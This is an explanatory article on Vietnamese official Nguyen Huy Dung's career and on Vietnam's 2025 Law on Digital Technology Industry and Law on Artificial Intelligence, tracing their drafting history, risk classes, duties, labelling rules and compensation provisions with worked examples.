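# Nguyen Huy Dung and Vietnam's Legislation on Digital Technology and AI

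## Nguyen Huy Dung's career and public statements on technology

Nguyen Huy Dung (Nguyễn Huy Dũng), born in 1983, has been Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism of Vietnam since May 2026. He is an information technology engineer who spent most of his career at the Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC), the former ministry for telecoms, digital policy and the press, and was one of its deputy ministers from 2020 to 2024. In those years MIC was drafting the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which covers artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and digital assets. The National Assembly passed it on 14 June 2025. Vietnam's other AI legislation of 2025, the Law on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), came from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MST).

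The press calls Nguyen Huy Dung "Mr Dung" because Vietnamese usage goes by the given name, which comes last. It uses the same name for other politicians, including Ho Quoc Dung, a Deputy Prime Minister. In November 2026 Ho Quoc Dung, not Nguyen Huy Dung, called for AI "Made in Vietnam" so that the country would not depend on platforms it could hardly control, as Tạ (2026) reported in *Phó Thủ tướng Hồ Quốc Dũng* for the state broadcaster VTV.

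### Offices held

Dung comes from Hanoi. He went to a high school for gifted students and the Hanoi University of Technology, then won a full scholarship to study information technology in Singapore, according to Trong Dat of the news site VietNamNet. By the time he was promoted to deputy minister, he had worked at MIC for 13 years. He started as a specialist, became deputy director and then director of the department for information security, and then headed the authority for IT application. This authority advised on and regulated the use of information technology in state agencies, enterprises and the community, according to Thuy Dung's *New Deputy Minister of Information and Communications appointed* on the government's news site.

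Trong Dat credits Nguyen Huy Dung with helping to prepare the Law on Cybersecurity and the documents that guide its use, and with advising on and editing the National Digital Transformation Programme, the state's plan to move government, business and daily life onto digital systems. The article also credits him with helping Vietnam climb 50 places in a global ranking of information safety between 2017 and 2019. However, it reports on a promotion ceremony, and such coverage tends to be generous. It also does not separate his work from that of his colleagues.

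Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc made Dung deputy minister in 2020, when Dung was 37. The minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, said at the ceremony that Dung was the only deputy minister in the country born in the 1980s. According to Tran's 2026 profile in VietNamNet, his fields at MIC were cybersecurity, digital transformation, digital infrastructure, digital government, digital economy and digital society. The World Economic Forum named him a Young Global Leader in 2023.

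The date he left MIC determines how much of the 2025 lawmaking he could have handled there. His departure took several steps because in Vietnam, a one-party state, the Communist Party assigns senior officials and state bodies then confirm them. Phạm (2024) gives the dates in *Approving the election results of the Chairman of the People's Committee*. The party's Central Secretariat appointed him deputy party secretary of Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi, on 27 August 2024. The provincial People's Council elected him chairman of the People's Committee, the head of the provincial government, on 6 September, and the Prime Minister approved the result on 14 September. Báo Trà Vinh (2024), a provincial newspaper, still listed him as an MIC deputy minister at a ceremony on 28 August, one day after the party decision. His work at MIC therefore ended within days of the end of August 2024.

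He was still chairman of Thai Nguyen in March 2025. Sometime in the next fourteen months he became a full-time member of the party's Central Steering Committee for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, a body of senior figures that coordinates policy across ministries. He held that job and was an alternate (non-voting) member of the Party Central Committee when he moved to the culture ministry on 21 May 2026.

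He remained involved in technology policy after taking the new post. On 9 June 2026 Prime Minister Le Minh Hung added him to the Government's own steering committee on the same subjects, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thứ trưởng Bộ VHTT&DL Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Ủy viên BCĐ* (2026). That committee also oversees Project 06, the state's scheme for population data and electronic identity. A day later he was deputy head of the committee's support team, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Tổ phó Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ* (2026).

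No official source shows Nguyen Huy Dung ever holding a post at MST, and Tran lists none among Dung's senior positions. In September 2026, the Prime Minister appointed Tran Trung Tinh, the rector of Can Tho University, as a new deputy minister there, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thủ tướng điều động, bổ nhiệm nhân sự 4 bộ, cơ quan* (2026).

### How a bill becomes law, and where a deputy minister fits

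Most Vietnamese laws begin in a ministry, which writes a draft and publishes it for comment. The Ministry of Justice appraises the draft. The Government, meaning the Prime Minister, the deputy prime ministers and the ministers acting together, then approves the bill and submits it to the National Assembly. A specialised Assembly committee examines the text, the Assembly's Standing Committee gives its opinion, and the Assembly's deputies debate, revise and vote on the bill. The text can change considerably at this stage, and the drafting ministry stays involved through the revisions.

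A deputy minister is not a member of the Government and has no vote when it approves a bill. The minister divides the ministry's fields among the deputies, who supervise the departments in their fields and answer to the minister. Being a deputy minister in the ministry that drafted a bill is therefore weak evidence of having shaped it, without knowing which deputy was responsible for the bill's field.

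At a briefing on 4 July 2024, MIC assigned its Department of IT and Communication Industry to draft the Digital Technology Industry Law and finish the national semiconductor strategy (VietNamNet, 2024). The technology industry is not among the six fields Tran lists for Dung. Digital economy is a related field, and a deputy for cybersecurity and digital infrastructure would normally have commented on such a bill, but this is a guess about how ministries work, and no document supports it.

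In January 2025, MIC released a new version of the draft, and the National Assembly deliberated on the bill on 6 January, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam's Draft Law* (2025). Dung had been in Thai Nguyen for four months by then, so he was in the ministry for at most the early drafting and had left before that version and the final vote.

MIC ceased to exist on 1 March 2025, when a government reorganisation took effect. MST absorbed most of its work, including telecoms, digital transformation and the digital technology industry. The Ministry of Public Security took over network information security, and the culture ministry took over the press and publishing. Nguyen Manh Hung also moved to MST, which later produced the AI Law. He attended a national conference on AI as Minister of Science and Technology in September 2025, VietNamNet reported.

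The reshuffle also brought former telecoms officials into the culture ministry. Phan Tam, another MIC deputy at the August 2024 ceremony, is now a deputy culture minister too. Most of Dung's former fields went elsewhere.

### Statements as deputy minister at MIC

In these years Dung spoke publicly mainly about digital transformation and seldom about AI. In May 2021 he told a teleconference with local authorities that digital transformation and cybersecurity were two aspects of one trend, and that the country needed both. He asked officials to determine which information systems they had to protect at all costs, and said they could handle the rest through risk management, according to CAND's *Cyber security and safety must be guaranteed during digital transformation* (2021). He also wanted to mobilise Vietnam's roughly 60,000 digital technology firms to work on problems the provinces shared.

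Dung's remark about risk concerned how much effort to spend on defending government computer systems against attack. It only slightly resembles the AI Law, which sets heavier duties for systems that could do more harm, because an AI regulator is concerned with what a working system may do to people.

An early 2023 VietNamNet interview gives the best view of how Dung reasons. Asked about technology putting millions of people out of work, he cited more than 630,000 Vietnamese workers whose employers had cut their hours since September 2022 because of falling foreign orders, not automation. He used the case to argue that an economy built on traditional manufacturing is exposed, that manual workers are the most affected, and that the solution is to digitise faster. He said the "real value" of digital transformation was to create new jobs and sources of income and to help unskilled workers change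 occupation. He did not explain how a laid-off garment worker would make that change, beyond saying that the digital economy would diversify business models and help people in remote areas into better-paid work.

He was more specific about data. Vietnam has the third-largest population in Southeast Asia, and more than 70 per cent of its people were online, producing millions of pieces of content and interactions a day. "If data is a new resource, Việt Nam is a rich country," he said, and he hoped it would support business with higher added value than outsourcing. But he compared data to oil, which is worth little without rigs, refineries and a distribution network. He said, without naming a source, that at least 70 per cent of digital transformation efforts worldwide fail, and that a leading cause is a lack of strategic vision and of the ability to execute on data. MIC's plans for that year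 included published measures of how well agencies and companies manage their data, and personal data stores so that people would not have to give the same information twice when using online public services.

His clearest statement on AI dates from June 2023. The Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) article *Vietnam chooses to go 'smart' with open data, AI* (2023) argues that the country has chosen to "go smart" rather than go fast. Public bodies would open up their data, and institutions, companies and individuals would use it with AI to create new value and a competitive edge. Dung said that with this orientation Vietnam would become "a technological country" that inherits human knowledge and contributes to it. The article also covers a conference on open data and AI on 8 June, which MIC organised with the World Bank and the province of Thua Thien-Hue, but does not mention him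 attending.

Nguyen Huy Dung presents AI as a tool for growth and open data as the policy to pursue. He has made no known public statement on the risks of AI.

Dung's next connection with AI was an order from his minister, Nguyen Manh Hung. At a ministry conference that autumn, the telecoms group Viettel presented a Vietnamese large language model and a "virtual assistant" built on it that lets civil servants look up laws and administrative documents. Hung instructed Dung to ask ministries and provinces for about 3,000 people to test the assistant with questions from their own work, on the theory that it would grow smarter with use (Báo Trà Vinh, 2023). Hung said that work was already under way to build and roll out four such assistants: for civil servants, the courts, the public, and lawmakers looking for contradictions between legal texts. He claimed that the judges' version had already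 cut their working time on cases by 30 per cent. The enthusiasm in the article is all Hung's, and it quotes nothing from Dung.

On 28 December 2023, Nguyen Huy Dung delivered the annual report to the National Committee for Digital Transformation. VietnamPlus' *Big steps forwards taken in national digital transformation* (2023) gives figures from the report and from the ministry. State agencies had put seven national databases into operation that year, and the country had 45 data centres and 1.5 million people working in information and digital technology. By the end of the year, 81 per cent of administrative procedures were available online, but people and agencies completed only 38.3 per cent of procedures that way.

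Dung comes closest to discussing online safety in these years in the same report. Of 3,192 government information systems, 2,074 (65 per cent) had an approved safety level. MIC had checked 4,770 websites, most of them belonging to state agencies, and labelled them trustworthy. Authorities had blocked 9,073 websites for breaking the law, of which 2,603 were fraudulent. VietnamPlus does not break down the other 6,470, and Vietnamese law prohibits a wide range of online content, so the blocked websites should not all be counted as scams. For 2024, Dung promised work on digital infrastructure and on applications for the digital economy. The agency's account of his priorities does not mention AI.

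Others spoke for MIC on rules for AI. At a press conference in April 2024, Nguyen Phu Tien said that regulation of virtual assistants and other AI should put people and businesses at the centre and prevent abuse of the technology, according to VOVWORLD's *Legal corridor created for AI development, application in Vietnam*. When the Posts and Telecommunications Institute of Technology opened a faculty of AI on 28 August 2024, Hung said its students should absorb the principles of transparency and explainability, respect for ethical values and human rights, and protection of privacy. Dung attended the ceremony, but Báo Trà Vinh attributes these principles only to the minister.

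### Statements in Thai Nguyen and at the culture ministry

As chairman of Thai Nguyen province, Dung talked about technology in terms of the products the province could sell and the people it could train. On 18 November 2024 he spoke at the local University of Information and Communication Technology (ICTU), which has more than 10,000 full-time students and offers degrees in AI and semiconductors. He urged the students to build "a digital Thai Nguyen" that would also be green and happy, and spoke of a "programming generation" that would apply programmers' thinking to the province's typical products. Much of the rest of the speech was advice on life, including self-study, reading, frugality and filial piety, according to ICTU's *Chairman of the Thai Nguyen Provincial People's Committee Nguyen Huy Dung* (2024).

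On 7 March 2025, Nguyen Huy Dung met the leadership of FPT, one of Vietnam's largest technology companies. He told them that the province took Resolution 57, the Politburo's December 2024 resolution on science, technology and digital transformation, as its "guiding principle". He asked FPT to consider building a data centre and a high-performance computing centre in the region, and offered the 81,000 students of Thai Nguyen University as the workforce. Hang Nga (2025) reports in *Chairman Nguyen Huy Dung works with FPT Leader on digital transformation* that he also asked for help with digital cinema and with turning the province's tea into a billion-dollar industry. AI developers need high-performance computing, but the article does not report him linking the proposed centre to AI.

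His most recent known remarks on technology come from a working session with the Vietnam Fine Arts Museum in Hanoi on 27 November 2026. He described technology as a means for the museum to carry out its mission, reach a wider public and develop the cultural industries, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng* (2026). The museum told him it had digitised more than 20,000 objects, including nine national treasures.

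## How the Law on Digital Technology Industry came to cover AI

The Digital Technology Industry Law mainly promotes business. It offers tax relief, help with land, and money for training and research to companies that make or supply digital technology. It also contains a short chapter of rules on AI. MIC had put such a chapter in the bill by August 2024, the year before MST drafted a separate AI law.

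### The 2024 drafts

Vietnamese bills carry the name of the National Assembly (Quốc hội) from the first draft, whoever wrote them. MIC's draft for public comment, Quốc hội's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, and its draft 4.0 of August 2024, Quốc hội's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2024), both carry that name and have the same title. Neither draft names AI in the article on the law's scope. The August draft has 68 articles and deals with AI in a definition, a ban and a chapter of four articles.

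It defined an AI system as a digital technology product that simulates human intelligence. Such a product uses data to analyse and infer automatically, and produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The ban covered developing, supplying or using AI to lure or deceive people, to discriminate, or to violate privacy, human rights or the interests of organisations and individuals. Because the ban depended on the purpose, a company whose hiring software discriminated by accident would probably not have broken it.

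The draft counted an AI system as high-risk if it could harm health, safety or people's lawful rights and interests. It also treated wide impact, many users and a large amount of computation in training as signs of high risk. It exempted systems that perform a narrow task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, or detect departures from earlier results. The EU's AI Act, which had come into force that same month, has very similar exemptions, but they apply only if the system poses no significant risk, a condition the Vietnamese draft lacked. Software that looks for a single type of cancer in scans performs a narrow task, so its maker could have argued that it was not high-risk, even though missing a tumour could harm a patient.

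Developers had to treat users fairly, protect personal data, warn users of security risks, keep logs, assess a system's safety before supplying it and manage the quality of training data. Providers, meaning whoever directly controlled a system, had most of the same duties. These duties applied to every AI system, so classing a system as high-risk had no effect in the draft itself. MIC left the Government to set the criteria for the high-risk class and to detail everyone's responsibilities and exemptions.

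The labelling rule was the broadest in the chapter. Every digital technology product made by AI needed a label, in a form that MIC would decide. These products included software and digital content, so on a literal reading the rule covered a great deal of ordinary material.

### From the Government's bill to the committee's revision

The Government submitted the bill to the National Assembly on 25 September 2024. The minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented and defended it there. The Assembly's committee for science, technology and environment later printed the Government's text beside its own revision in *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, which lets readers follow the changes clause by clause.

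The Government's bill replaced the August draft's two short clauses on AI with six principles. The new ones included transparency, explainability, accountability and risk-based regulation (setting duties according to the harm that a system's use could cause). The bill also created a separate class of "high-impact" systems, defined by wide reach, many users and heavy training computation, so size alone would no longer make a popular chatbot high-risk. But its list of state policies for the industry left out the encouragement of safe and trustworthy AI, which the August draft had included.

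The Assembly's Standing Committee reviewed the bill on 8 October, and a revised version came up for discussion on 6 January 2025. The revision in the comparison table gives MST the tasks that the Government's bill had given to MIC, so it probably dates from around March 2025, when MST absorbed most of MIC.

In this revision the committee named AI in the law's scope for the first time, along with semiconductors and digital assets, and stated that the law applied to foreign organisations and individuals as well as Vietnamese ones. It made several changes to the AI chapter:

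- It cut the principle that AI should not replace people, and kept the principle that AI should not escape human control.
- It added respect for national values, and told the ministries to write ethical guidelines for AI in their own fields.
- It limited labelling to types of product on a list that MST would draw up.
- It exempted open-source developers from the developers' duties.
- It required providers to give users technical documents on how a system's algorithm works.

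The cut to the first principle is short, but it matters. If taken seriously, a rule against AI replacing people would have been a rule about jobs, and it would have fit poorly in a law whose principles also include higher productivity.

The committee also added a duty for developers to comply with intellectual property law. Six days before the Government submitted the bill, Thời báo Ngân hàng's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số cần bảo hộ nội dung* (2024) reported that IFPI, the international federation of record companies, wanted changes to MIC's draft because it was worried about AI developers appropriating protected works, which they value because AI needs high-quality input. There is no evidence that IFPI's request led to the new clause. The clause would also have given record companies little, since developers already had to obey intellectual property law and the clause did not settle whether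 they need permission to train on a song.

### Nguyen Huy Dung's part in the drafting

Nguyen Huy Dung was at MIC for most or all of the work on draft 4.0 and had moved to Thai Nguyen before the Government submitted the bill. Any influence he had as a deputy minister would therefore have been on the August draft or earlier ones. The six principles, the high-impact class and the narrower labelling rule all first appear in later versions.

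No known document records Nguyen Huy Dung drafting, presenting or defending the AI provisions. The drafts do not show whether he was involved, because bills do not normally credit individual officials. The technology industry was not among his published fields.

### The definition and the AI chapter

The National Assembly passed the law on 14 June 2025. Its definition of an AI system differs from the one in the drafts and has four main parts, which also appear in the definitions used by the OECD and the EU:

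1. **Autonomy.** The system can operate to some degree without a person directing each step. The degree varies: a spam filter has a little autonomy, and an agent that plans and books a trip has much more.
2. **Adaptation.** The system can change after people have started using it, as a video service does when it learns from what its viewers watch.
3. **Inference from input.** The system works out from the data it receives what output to produce. A payroll program that applies a fixed formula does not do this.
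4. **Outputs that affect surroundings.** The system's predictions, content, recommendations or decisions can change something in the physical or digital world, such as the speed of a car or the order of search results.

This definition is easier to apply than the August one. Regulators would have struggled to decide whether a program "simulates human intelligence", but they can check what it takes in and what it does. However, many AI models stay the same after release until their makers update them, so a regulator who treated adaptation as a strict requirement would exclude a lot of AI.

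The Assembly changed the definition in the last weeks before the vote, and may have changed other wording too. The rules described below come from the bill as it stood on 29 April 2025, less than seven weeks before it passed.

The chapter kept the six principles. One is that AI should serve human prosperity and happiness, without discrimination and with respect for privacy, national values and ethics. Another is that it should be transparent, explainable and under human control, with someone accountable for it. The other four are security, risk-based regulation throughout a system's life, responsible innovation with international cooperation, and attention to energy use and the environment.

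The bill now defined a high-risk system as one that could do *serious* harm to health, people's rights and interests, the public interest, or social order and safety. The exemptions were tighter than in August. A system with a specific task was exempt only if it affected a narrow range of people or things, and one that checked human work for errors was exempt only if it was not meant to replace a human decision. However, the bill also exempted systems that help people optimise the results of their work, which could cover most office software.

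The bill defined high-impact systems by their number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and volume of data instead of training computation, and added the condition that they serve many purposes. It gave no thresholds. Both high-risk and high-impact systems would have to meet requirements on technical standards, record-keeping, transparency, data governance, inspection and cybersecurity, but the bill only listed these topics and left the Government to write the requirements.

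There were two disclosure rules. A system that interacts directly with people had to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. Digital products on MST's list had to carry a mark that either a machine or a user could recognise. The first rule was new since the committee's revision. It probably does more for the public than the August labelling rule would have, because a chatbot can mislead people in a way that, say, an AI-written spreadsheet formula does not.

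Duties had also moved from developers to providers and deployers. Developers now only had to follow the principles. Providers, redefined as those who put a system on the market under their own brand, had to assess and manage its risks, monitor its safety, protect data and handle complaints. Deployers, those who control a system in use, had to keep it within its permitted purpose and ensure human oversight. This shift makes sense for many harms, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. It works less well for faults that arise in training, which a deployer may be unable to find. The specific duty to obey intellectual property law had also moved to providers and deployers, although a general ban on infringement still covered everyone in the industry.

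### The argument over regulating AI in an industry law

The drafts and the commentary on them suggest a four-premise argument for putting AI rules in a law meant to help companies grow.

1. AI is a digital technology product. The drafts define it as one, so a law on the digital technology industry would have a gap without it.
2. Vietnam wants an AI industry of its own. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's Digital Tech Industry Law* (2025) describes AI, semiconductors and digital assets as the core of the country's strategy for a competitive digital economy.
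3. AI creates risks that the state has to manage. Thời báo Ngân hàng's *Quản lý rủi ro bởi AI bằng cơ chế luật pháp* gives the example of news, citing a survey of nearly 100,000 people that found worldwide concern about the use of AI to produce it.
4. Safety helps the industry to grow, because people buy technology that they trust and investors prefer to know the rules in advance.

The conclusion is that one law should both promote AI and manage its risks. *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, an article in the trade magazine *Điện tử và Ứng dụng*, praises the AI chapter on these grounds, calling it a strategic vision.

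The first three premises are hard to dispute, but they would support a separate AI law just as well. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is only partly true. Trust helps to sell a medical device or a banking app, but some harms fall on people who are not customers, such as a job applicant whom a company's software rejects or a musician whose recordings train a model. The company loses little business by treating these people badly, so in such cases promotion and risk control conflict. The ministry in charge then has to choose between growing an industry it is supposed to build and protecting people outside it.

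The drafting history gives this objection some support. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the labelling rule was narrowed from all AI products to those on a list, the developers' detailed duties were removed, and "developing" was dropped from the ban on harmful AI, leaving only supplying, deploying and using it. The incentives were more concrete from the start. Under the August draft, AI projects would receive the most favourable corporate tax treatment available, and data centres costing at least 2 trillion dong (about US$80 million) would receive special support. The committee's revision named AI data centres but raised the threshold to 6 trillion dong.

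Not every change favoured companies. The duties to disclose chatbots and ensure human oversight came late in the process, as did the inclusion of public-interest harms. Labelling every AI product would have been nearly unworkable, so dropping that requirement was not necessarily a concession to industry.

The drafters responded to the objection through the bill's design. Risk-based regulation is supposed to leave most companies alone and put the burden on systems that could do serious damage. The bill also included a regulatory sandbox, in which a company could test a new product under official supervision with some rules suspended. The authorities would use the results to judge the product's risks and decide how to regulate it. In the April version, a trial could last two years, with one extension of up to two more. A company that followed the terms could escape administrative penalties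 and criminal liability for damage beyond its control, but it would still have to compensate other people for harm.

This is a reasonable answer for new products whose risks nobody understands yet. It is weaker for the AI chapter as a whole, because risk-based regulation needs detailed duties for risky systems, and the bill postponed these to later decrees. The financial and investment incentives took effect first, on 1 July 2025, and the rest of the law on 1 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam*, a summary by the law firm. The AI Law took effect only two months later, on 1 March 2026, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news site.

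## How the Law on Artificial Intelligence classifies and regulates risk

The National Assembly passed the AI Law on 10 December 2025, less than six months after the Digital Technology Industry Law. The new law repealed the industry law's AI chapter and four other AI provisions but left its tax and investment incentives in place. It also offers AI companies the highest support available under the industry law and several other laws.

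Vietnam may have passed a second law because the industry law's chapter on AI mostly listed topics for later decrees, though the enacted text gives no reason. The AI Law specifies who classifies a system, who checks it, who reports an accident and who pays for the damage. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, traces many of the law's concepts to the EU's AI Act.

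Minister Nguyen Manh Hung and two of his deputies at MST, Bui Hoang Phuong and Bui The Duy, publicly argued for the law. No known source links Nguyen Huy Dung to the drafting, and the law's text does not name any drafters.

The new law keeps the industry law's conflict of interest, because MST leads on both promoting and controlling AI. Seven of the law's 35 articles deal with risk classes and the duties attached to them, and ten with infrastructure, funding, training and support for companies. MST is also due to set up a national AI development fund in 2026–2027, according to VietnamPlus.

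### What counts as AI

The AI Law defines AI as the electronic performance of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. Its definition of an AI system keeps the four parts of the industry law's definition, including the requirement that the system infer outputs from its inputs, and adds a fifth, that the system be designed to perform those abilities.

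Since a system has to pass both tests, the change doesn't extend the law to any new systems, and it may exclude some software. For example, a program that forecasts a city's electricity demand infers a prediction from data, but its maker could argue that this is arithmetic and has little to do with human judgment.

The English translations differ on whether an AI system must be able to adapt. In VGP's version, a system must "have self-adaptation ability after deployment". Another translation, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness". The second reading is more plausible, because the first would exclude many of the chatbots and image generators that the law's labelling rules address.

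The law does not apply to AI activities solely for national defence, security or cryptography.

### The three classes and who assigns them

High-risk AI systems could significantly harm life, health, people's lawful rights and interests, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or with something AI has made. All other systems are low-risk.

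So the medium-risk class covers deception rather than moderate harm in general. Software that could cost its users a modest sum without deceiving anyone would be low-risk.

The provider classifies a system's risk before anyone uses it. If the risk is medium or high, the provider must prepare a dossier and notify MST through an online portal. A provider that cannot decide on a class may ask the ministry for guidance. Companies that use the system keep the provider's classification, but they must reclassify the system with the provider if they modify it in ways that create new or higher risks.

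Many of the details are in Decree 142, which the Government issued on 30 April 2026 and which took effect the next day, two months after the law did, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Under the decree, providers classify systems, not models, as index.vn explains, so a large language model is classified only as a component of a particular product. MST provides an optional self-assessment tool.

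MST launched the portal later still, on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). For almost six months, then, the law required companies to send notifications and accident reports through a website that had not officially opened.

### The list of high-risk systems

The definition of high risk is broad, but its practical reach is much narrower. Only systems on a list issued by the Prime Minister's office carry the high-risk duties, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. That list is Decision 33/2026, which Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed on 30 June 2026 and which took effect on 15 August. It has 46 entries, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026), in six sectors:

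- **Transport (31 entries):** these include highly autonomous driving, the control of road and railway signals, and the operation of critical transport infrastructure.
- **Education:** systems that test, grade or rank learners automatically, monitor their behaviour, or provide self-study material from uncontrolled data sources.
- **Ethnic affairs and religion:** systems that rank applications for benefits under ethnic policy, approve or reject registrations, suspend benefits on suspicion of fraud, or infer a person's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes.
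- **Banking:** systems that carry out electronic transactions or decide on credit by themselves.
- **Healthcare:** surgical robots and systems that assist surgery.
- **Court proceedings:** large-scale biometric identification in civil cases brought in the public interest.

Many entries apply only if the system's output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. The list doesn't include hiring software, although such software can harm a person's interests in the way the law's definition describes.

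### Duties

The law divides responsibility among four roles. The same company can hold more than one of them.

| Role | Who it is | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains, tests or fine-tunes a model or system | Use data lawfully; fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident |
| Provider | Puts the system on the market or into use under its own name | Classify and assess the system, manage its risks and data, keep records, make human oversight possible |
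| Deployer | Uses the system in professional or commercial work or to provide a service | Keep to the intended purpose, protect data, make sure people can intervene, compensate victims |
| User | Interacts with the system or uses its output | Follow instructions, leave its features alone, report incidents to the deployer |

A high-risk system must be checked against the law's requirements before it enters service and again after any significant change. Decision 33 specifies, for each system it lists, whether an outside body must certify it or the provider may assess it alone. Foreign providers need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If their system requires outside certification, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

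Providers and deployers must also give people affected by a system a general description of how it works and a warning about its risks. They do not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, this rule lets them learn roughly how the system works but does not entitle them to the reason for the rejection.

State agencies must also write and publish an impact assessment before relying on a high-risk system or any other system that significantly affects human rights, social equality or the public interest. The published version excludes secrets and personal data. The official who makes a decision remains responsible for it, whatever the software recommended.

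Providers and deployers of low-risk systems have few duties, but they must answer the authorities' questions if there are signs of a violation or of harm to someone's rights. For high-risk systems, a successful trial in a regulatory sandbox can count towards the conformity assessment or reduce a company's other duties.

### Bans and labels

The AI Law bans certain acts whatever the risk class of the system, and has no "unacceptable" class. It prohibits using AI to exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, the elderly or ethnic minorities in order to cause harm. It also prohibits imitating real people or events to deceive others deliberately and systematically, if this seriously harms their rights. Other bans cover training on data obtained in breach of privacy or intellectual property law, disabling human oversight, and removing mandatory labels.

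The vaguest ban is on creating or spreading fake content capable of seriously harming national security or public order, even if no harm has occurred. The authorities decide what could endanger public order, which in a one-party state gives them a lot of discretion over political speech.

The labelling rules are more precise:

- A system that talks to people must be designed so that they know it is AI.
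- Providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated audio, images and video. Text is exempt from this rule.
- Deployers must tell the public when AI-made or AI-edited content, including text, could confuse them about whether an event or person is real.
- Audio, images or video that imitate a real person or recreate a real event need a clearly recognisable label. Films and other artistic works may carry it in a form that does not spoil them.

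Decree 142 lets deployers choose the display format of labels, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). This avoids the cost of a single official design, but the public will have to recognise many different labels.

### Incidents, compensation and fines

A serious incident is one that causes or risks significant harm to people, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. When one occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall. MLex's title indicates that the final decree gave companies more time to report than the draft did.

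The compensation rule is stricter than the rest of the law. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must pay the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. The exceptions are emergencies, events beyond anyone's control, and damage that the victim alone caused on purpose. The rule helps victims, who do not have to find out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake. It is harder on a small school or clinic, which has to pay first and then pursue a much larger supplier.

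The law sets no fines and leaves them to the Government. In November 2026 the Government published Decree 401, which sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about US$8,000) for organisations and half that for individuals for violations in the digital technology industry, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree takes effect on 22 December (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Decree 401*, 2026). But it enforces the industry law, which no longer contains the AI chapter, and there is no known schedule of fines for breaching duties under the AI Law. A ceiling of US$8,000 would hardly deter a large bank if the Government adopted it for those breaches too.

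Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, listed systems that enter service in the six months after 15 August 2026 also generally have until 1 March 2027. As of December 2026, the law's strictest requirements therefore apply to hardly anyone yet. The authorities can still stop an existing system if they find that it risks serious harm.

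### Three cases

Software that marks possible tumours on hospital scans for a radiologist to review is probably low-risk under the law, so its provider does not have to notify MST. The tool seems to meet the definition of high risk, because a missed tumour can kill, but the healthcare entries on the high-risk list cover only surgery, so none of the high-risk duties apply. It also does not deceive anyone, since the radiologist knows what it is.

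Other rules partly fill the gap. The AI Law requires AI in healthcare to be safe for patients and reliable in real use, and lets ministries write detailed rules for their own sectors. The law firm Viet An Law explains that products containing AI must also satisfy the ordinary law for their sector. For a diagnostic tool, that means the rules on medical devices. However, a patient whose tumour the tool missed could not use the AI Law's no-fault compensation rule, which covers only high-risk systems. The August 2024 draft of the industry law would probably have exempted such a tool too.

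If a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website under its own brand, using a foreign company's language model, the bank is both provider and deployer, and the foreign company is a developer. The model itself has no risk class. If customers could mistake the chatbot for a person, it is medium-risk, and the bank must write a dossier, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology (MST) and make sure customers know they are talking to AI.

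The bank might argue that a clearly labelled chatbot confuses nobody and is therefore low-risk. That would exempt it from the dossier and the notification, but not from the disclosure required of any system that deals directly with people. If the bank let the chatbot transfer money or approve loans by itself, the same software would need a conformity assessment, because both uses are on the list. The bank would also have to compensate customers for damage even if it had followed every rule.

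If someone makes a realistic synthetic video of a minister announcing a policy that does not exist, the provider of the video generator must have built in a machine-readable mark. A company that publishes the video must label it clearly because it imitates a real person. A private individual who posts it for fun is a user under the law, not a deployer, so the main labelling duty does not apply to them directly. However, users of medium-risk systems must also comply with the labelling regulations.

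The AI Law bans the video, even if it is labeled, if its maker set out to deceive people systematically and caused serious harm, or if the video could seriously endanger public order.

Other laws may matter more here in practice because they carry fines. Since 1 July 2026, individuals who share fake or defamatory information that damages someone's reputation on social media have faced fines of 20 to 30 million dong (roughly US$800 to US$1,200), according to Xinhua's *Vietnam to fine social media users for spreading fake news*. A separate decree has required news organisations to label misleading AI content since the same day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026). Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter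 penalties for deepfakes in May. The new Law on Data Security also prohibits using AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026).

### The argument for risk-based regulation

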